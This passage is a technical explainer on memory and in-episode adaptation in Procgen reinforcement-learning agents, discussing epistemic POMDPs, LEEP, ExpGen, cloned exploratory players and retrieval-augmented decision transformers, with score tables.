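If the timer drops only by the usual amount for a shot, red is the enemy. The agent then knows what to attack for the rest of the level if it remembers the result. It might misread the timer at 64 by 64 pixels. If it misreads one drop in ten, it can be 90% sure after one hit and 98.8% sure after a second hit with the same result.

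If a policy's input contains no trace of the hit, the policy performs at chance no matter how often it picks each colour, as in the earlier example of an ambiguous frame. A stack of four frames helps only while it includes frames showing the timer both before and after the hit.

To quantify the difference, suppose the timer starts at 400 steps, each shot removes 10, hitting a friendly ship removes another 30, and every shot hits its target.

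| Agent | Average enemy ships hit |
|---|---|
| Sees the target colour | 40 |
| Remembers the result of its first shot | 38 |
| Always attacks the same colour | 20 |
| Picks a colour at random for every shot | About 8 |

The agent with memory hits 40 ships if its first guess is right and 36 if it is wrong. The agent that always attacks red hits 40 ships in half of the levels and none in the other half. Picking at random does worse because the mistakes use up the timer in every level. In this example, memory adds an average of 18 ships over always attacking red, and seeing the colour adds 20.

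These figures depend on later frames looking the same whichever colour the agent hit. But an agent might record what it learned in what appears on screen. For example, an agent with four frames could move its ship to the left after learning that red is friendly and stay there, so that the ship's position records the answer. A researcher would have to check for this before treating a high score as evidence of internal memory.

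Standard Plunder does not require inference during the episode. Among the standard games, BossFight comes closest to requiring task inference, but knowing its hidden constants would probably not change what the player should do.

### Uncertainty when every frame is complete

The strongest objection to the view that the levels require no inference is that an agent trained on only a few levels may not know how to interpret a new one, even if the frame shows everything. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the best behaviour on new levels may then be to try something, observe the result and adapt.

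Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read the maps perfectly, so reading the map is the best strategy. If it reads only 90% of the maps in new zoos correctly, looking through the windows is better there. If a mistake only wastes time, an even better strategy is to follow the map first and look through the windows if the otters aren't there, which would succeed in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 99.5% of new zoos. To do this, the robot has to know that following the map has already failed.

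Ghosh and colleagues formalize the idea as an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. Let D be everything the agent could learn from its training levels, and let W be one possible version of the whole game that is consistent with D. The different versions agree on the training levels but disagree about what happens on others. Each episode works as follows:

1. Draw a version W from P(W | D), the probability of each version given the training data.
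2. Let the agent play in W until the episode ends, without telling it which version it is in.
3. Draw a new version for the next episode.

The full state is the pair (W, s), where s is the ordinary state of the game, and the agent observes only s. The transition rule keeps W fixed:

P((W′, s′) | (W, s), a) = 1[W′ = W] · P_W(s′ | s, a)

The game is then partially observable even if s is completely visible. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return on new levels equals its return in this POMDP:

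E[test return of π | D] = E over W from P(W | D) of J_W(π)

This result assumes that the real game was drawn from the agent's initial distribution. The best policy in a POMDP generally depends on the history, because events during the episode give clues about W. In Maze, for example, a failed attempt to reach the cheese is evidence that the agent has misread the picture.

This is consistent with M being near zero in standard Maze. M compares the best policies for the real game, and a policy that can read every maze gains nothing from memory. The epistemic POMDP compares the best policies one could choose after seeing only the training levels. The need to adapt comes from having few training levels, so it should shrink as their number grows.

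### Repeated guesses at an image

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate the problem with pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. The agent sees one picture and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 times. The episode ends early if it guesses correctly. They trained the agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones.

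The agent was trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. On a new picture, the trained agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. Two simple alternatives did equally well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the categories in order, from most to least probable.

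A smaller example shows how much of the improvement needs memory. Suppose an agent assigns accurate probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible labels.

| Strategy | Memory | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the most probable label, up to 20 times | None | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Guess in proportion to the probabilities | None | 2 |
| Guess in proportion to their square roots | None | 1.68 |
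| Eliminate labels in order | Yes | 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 |

The two random strategies ignore the limit of 20 guesses. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the square-root rule is the best strategy without memory when future mistakes count in full. It reduces the expected number of wrong guesses from 8 to 1.68, and memory reduces it further to 0.5. An agent without memory can therefore get most of the benefit by acting randomly when it is unsure.

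But the randomness has to come at the right moments. In another of their examples, the agent descends through a series of forks, and the goal is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row. With ten forks, the best strategy without memory is to choose a side at random at the top and keep going that way, which finds the goal on half of attempts. An agent that chooses at random at every fork finds it once in 1,024 attempts. One that keeps to its side but turns the wrong way at 10% of the later forks succeeds about 19% of the time. PPO usually includes a small reward for randomness, but this reward doesn't depend on where the agent is uncertain.

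### Why ordinary training does not teach adaptation

An agent learns what to do after a mistake only if it makes mistakes during training. Once the image-guessing agent has memorized its 10,000 pictures, its first guess is always right, so it never needs a good second guess. If an agent fails on 1% of its training levels and 40% of new ones, it should adapt 40 times as often in testing as in training.

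An LSTM doesn't solve this problem, because it lets the agent remember a failed attempt, but training on familiar levels does little to reward using that memory. The GRU results in Maze fit this explanation. Equal scores from ordinarily trained agents are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent that had learned to adapt would do better.

Memory can make generalization worse. Zisselman and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent agent on 128 mazes in which it saw only its own position. The agent reached the goal in 85% of training episodes but did no better than a random policy on new mazes. It had learned to infer which training maze it was in from its own movements, which does not help in a maze it has never seen.

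### LEEP

Ghosh and colleagues designed the algorithm LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP) to make an agent act more cautiously on unfamiliar levels. It trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the 200 training levels, drawn with replacement. If each sample consists of 200 draws, it contains about 127 different levels on average. Because the samples only partly overlap, disagreements between the policies indicate where the training data leave the best action uncertain.

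To choose an action, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four policies assigns to each action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π(a | s) = max over i of π_i(a | s) / Σ over a′ of max over i of π_i(a′ | s)

At a junction, for example, three policies might go left with probability 0.95 while the fourth goes right with probability 0.95. An average of the four would go left 72.5% of the time. LEEP goes left or right with equal probability, so the fourth policy counts as much as the other three together. During training, a penalty for differing from the combined policy keeps the four from diverging unnecessarily.

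All four policies see only the current frame, so LEEP has no memory. It approximates adaptation with randomness, as the square-root rule does.

Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO on Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, using 200 easy training levels and five runs per game. LEEP scored higher on new levels in every game except BigFish, where the two were about equal. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP's did not. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty scored between PPO and LEEP in Maze.

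Their results appear only as curves, but Zisselman and colleagues (2023) later compared the algorithms in all sixteen games and reported numerical scores. After 25 million steps, LEEP averaged 6.6 in Maze to PPO's 5.6, and 4.5 in Heist to PPO's 2.4. In Dodgeball, LEEP scored 1.9 and PPO 2.2 at that point, but LEEP led by 4.6 to 3.7 after 50 million steps.

LEEP scored far below PPO in some of the other games, averaging 3.2 against 24.9 in StarPilot and 0.5 against 7.4 in BossFight. A random move usually wastes a little time in a maze but can be fatal in a shooting game. Caution on new levels can't be the whole explanation, though, because LEEP also scored only 5.3 on its training levels in StarPilot, compared with 29.0 for PPO. In the original design, the four policies split the training steps a single PPO agent would receive, so each learns from only a quarter of them.

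### ExpGen and exploration that uses memory

LEEP acts randomly when its policies disagree, which is an inefficient way to search a maze. Zisselman and colleagues (2023) replaced the random actions with a policy trained to explore. Their algorithm, ExpGen (Explore to Generalize), has two parts:

- Ten feedforward policies learn to collect reward in the usual way.
- One recurrent policy with a GRU learns to visit as many different states as possible, ignoring the game's reward.

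In a new level, ExpGen follows the ten policies when enough of them choose the same action. The threshold is six in Maze and eight in Heist. When too few agree, it follows the exploration policy for a random number of steps, which may bring the agent to a place where enough of the ten do.

The exploration policy earns a reward for reaching a frame that differs from those it has already seen in the episode:

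r_t = log ‖x_t − x_near‖

Here x_t is a shrunken copy of the current frame, and x_near is the second most similar frame from earlier in the episode. In Maze, the frame shows every wall and the cheese, but it doesn't show where the mouse has been. Memory is therefore useful to a policy rewarded for exploring in a way that it isn't under the ordinary reward, even though the levels are the same.

Exploration also generalized much better than reward-seeking. With 200 training levels in Maze, agents trained to explore earned 1.7% less exploration reward on new levels than in training, while agents trained on the game's own reward earned 38.8% less of that reward. In Jumper, the drops were 8.5% and 27.5%. The researchers suggest that an agent can memorize the route to the cheese but has less to memorize when it has to go everywhere.

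The table compares test scores from the 2023 experiments. All agents trained on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps, with ten runs each.

| Agent | Memory | Maze | Heist |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 5.6 ± 0.1 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| PPO with a GRU | Whole policy | 5.4 ± 0.3 | Not reported |
| Ensemble with random actions when it disagrees | None | 6.2 ± 0.2 | Not reported |
| LEEP | None | 6.6 ± 0.2 | 4.5 ± 0.3 |
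| ExpGen | Exploration policy only | 8.3 ± 0.2 | 7.4 ± 0.2 |

ExpGen raised the normalized score from 0.12 to 0.66 in Maze and from −0.17 to 0.60 in Heist. As Ghosh and colleagues argued, an agent can thus benefit greatly from changing its behaviour during an episode even when everything relevant is visible in the frame.

The results don't show how much of ExpGen's benefit comes from memory. Without its GRU, the exploration policy explored much less well in Maze. In Jumper, the GRU helped with 200 training levels, but the advantage shrank with more. In Miner, it helped only with more than 500 levels. However, the paper doesn't report results for a full ExpGen agent whose exploration policy had no memory. The gap of about 2 points between ExpGen and the ensemble with random actions measures the benefit of trained exploration, and memory is only part of that.

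The exploration policy may not need to remember much, either. The researchers used always following the right-hand wall as a benchmark for good exploration in Maze, and their policy reached more than 90% of its score. Two successive frames are usually enough to follow a wall, so a short stack of frames might replace the GRU in Maze. ExpGen's success there would then be weak evidence that the game requires a long memory.

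ExpGen uses exploration to work around the agent's failure to read the maze, whereas sharper images and better image processing, which also raised scores in Maze and Heist, correct that failure. An agent that could read every maze would not need to explore. ExpGen also benefits because these games don't penalize wasted steps and a wrong turn is rarely fatal. It brought little or no gain over PPO in several other games, and in Plunder it averaged 5.5 to PPO's 7.8.

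### Cloning players who could not see the maze

A policy can also learn exploratory behaviour from people. The 2025 experiments with human players used behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict a demonstrator's actions. In Maze and Heist, the researchers collected 20 successful runs on each of 200 levels from players who saw the full screen, and from "blindfolded" players who saw only their immediate surroundings.

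The stored data contained complete frames in both cases, so the two cloned agents differed only in the behaviour they copied. Players who saw everything probably took the shortest route, while blindfolded players had to explore, turn back and try again.

Both clones did well on their training levels, but only the clone of the blindfolded players kept improving on new levels. The scores below come from a Maze experiment with 100 training levels.

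| Demonstrations | Total steps | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 runs by sighted players | 57,166 | 3.35 ± 0.29 |
| 4,608 runs by sighted players | 115,290 | 3.65 ± 0.30 |
| 2,000 runs by blindfolded players | 103,238 | 6.37 ± 0.47 |

In the second row, the clone of the sighted players scored far lower despite training on slightly more steps, so the extra data from the blindfolded players' longer runs cannot alone explain the gap. Both scores of the sighted players' clone are below 5, the average of a blind agent in easy Maze. A clone of players who almost never took a wrong turn has few examples of how to recover from one.

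Zisselman and colleagues (2025) also derive an upper limit on how far a clone can fall short of the best possible play on new levels. One term of this limit grows with

√(I / m)

where m is the number of levels in the demonstrations and I measures how much the demonstrator's decisions draw on information about the particular level. Reducing I to a quarter has the same effect on this term as collecting demonstrations on four times as many levels. A blindfold reduces I, though one that hides too much would leave the demonstrator wandering almost at random. The limit is a worst case, so it gives a reason for the improvement without predicting its size.

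Both clones had a GRU, which the researchers included because exploration depends on what the player has already tried. The experiment shows that exploratory behaviour transfers better to new levels. The researchers report no clone without memory, so it is unclear whether a feedforward network could have copied enough of this behaviour to do equally well.

### Playing the same task again

Inference during an episode is more valuable when the agent can reuse the result. If the same hidden level returns in the next episode, the agent can find out what it needs to know on the first attempt and use it on later ones. This in-context learning should improve the agent's performance from one episode to the next without changing its network's weights.

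*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) tested for such improvement. Its agent, RA-DT, is a transformer trained on recorded play to predict the next action. RA-DT stores its own earlier episodes in an external memory, searches them for situations like the current one and gives more weight to episodes with high returns. The researchers compared it with three other transformers that received up to two episodes of past play as direct input.

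In Dark-Room, the agent sees only its coordinates in an empty room and earns a point for every step it spends on an invisible goal. The goal stays in the same place for 40 episodes. In a room of 10 × 10 cells, an agent that starts in a corner and searches row by row needs about 50 steps on average to find the goal. If it remembers the location, it needs an average of 9 steps in the next episode. With 100 steps per episode, its return rises from about 50 to about 91.

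RA-DT came close to the best possible score in the 10 × 10 room after 40 episodes. The same kind of transformer without the external memory did not improve. In rooms of 20 × 20 and 40 × 20 cells, RA-DT still improved but remained well below the best possible score.

Maze-Runner is closer to Procgen. Its agent has to visit up to three goals in the right order in a generated 15 × 15 maze, using readings of the distance to nearby walls. The agents trained on 100 mazes and were tested for 30 episodes on each of 20 new ones. RA-DT was the only agent whose score rose over the episodes. It reached an average reward of about 0.4 on new mazes, compared with 0.65 on training mazes.

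Schmied and colleagues trained agents on 12 Procgen games and tested them on familiar levels, new levels of the same games, and the four remaining games. RA-DT had the highest average score in all three settings, but no agent's scores rose from one episode to the next. The study treats each game as a task and the seed as a source of variation within it, so these results are mainly about learning a game through repeated play. Unless the seed also stayed fixed across episodes, they do not show whether an agent can learn a particular level.

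Flat scores have the same three possible explanations as equal ones. Schmied and colleagues point out that scores didn't improve in any of their fully observable environments, which would fit the idea that the agents had nothing to learn from repeating a level. But the four remaining games were new to the agents, so there was presumably a lot to learn. Even in standard Maze, repeating a level could help a weak agent. If an agent finds the cheese in 56% of attempts, as PPO did on new levels, and each attempt is independent, it has a 91% chance of finding it at least once in three attempts. If it remembered that route, it would succeed on every later attempt.

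The training method is a more likely cause. An agent trained to predict the next action in a recording doesn't learn which actions were good, so it may copy its own earlier mistakes. Schmied and colleagues saw this in Dark-Room. They also suggest that 12 games may be too few for an agent to learn how to pick up a new one.

Procgen's existing settings allow a more direct test. When num_levels is 1, every episode uses the level specified by start_level. A researcher could train a recurrent agent with reinforcement learning on blocks of ten episodes, keeping its internal state within each block and changing start_level between blocks. With thousands of levels in training, the agent would have little chance to memorize them and a direct incentive to use what it learned in the first episode. Running this test on the version of Plunder without a target colour would show whether the agent still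 wastes its first shot in the second episode.
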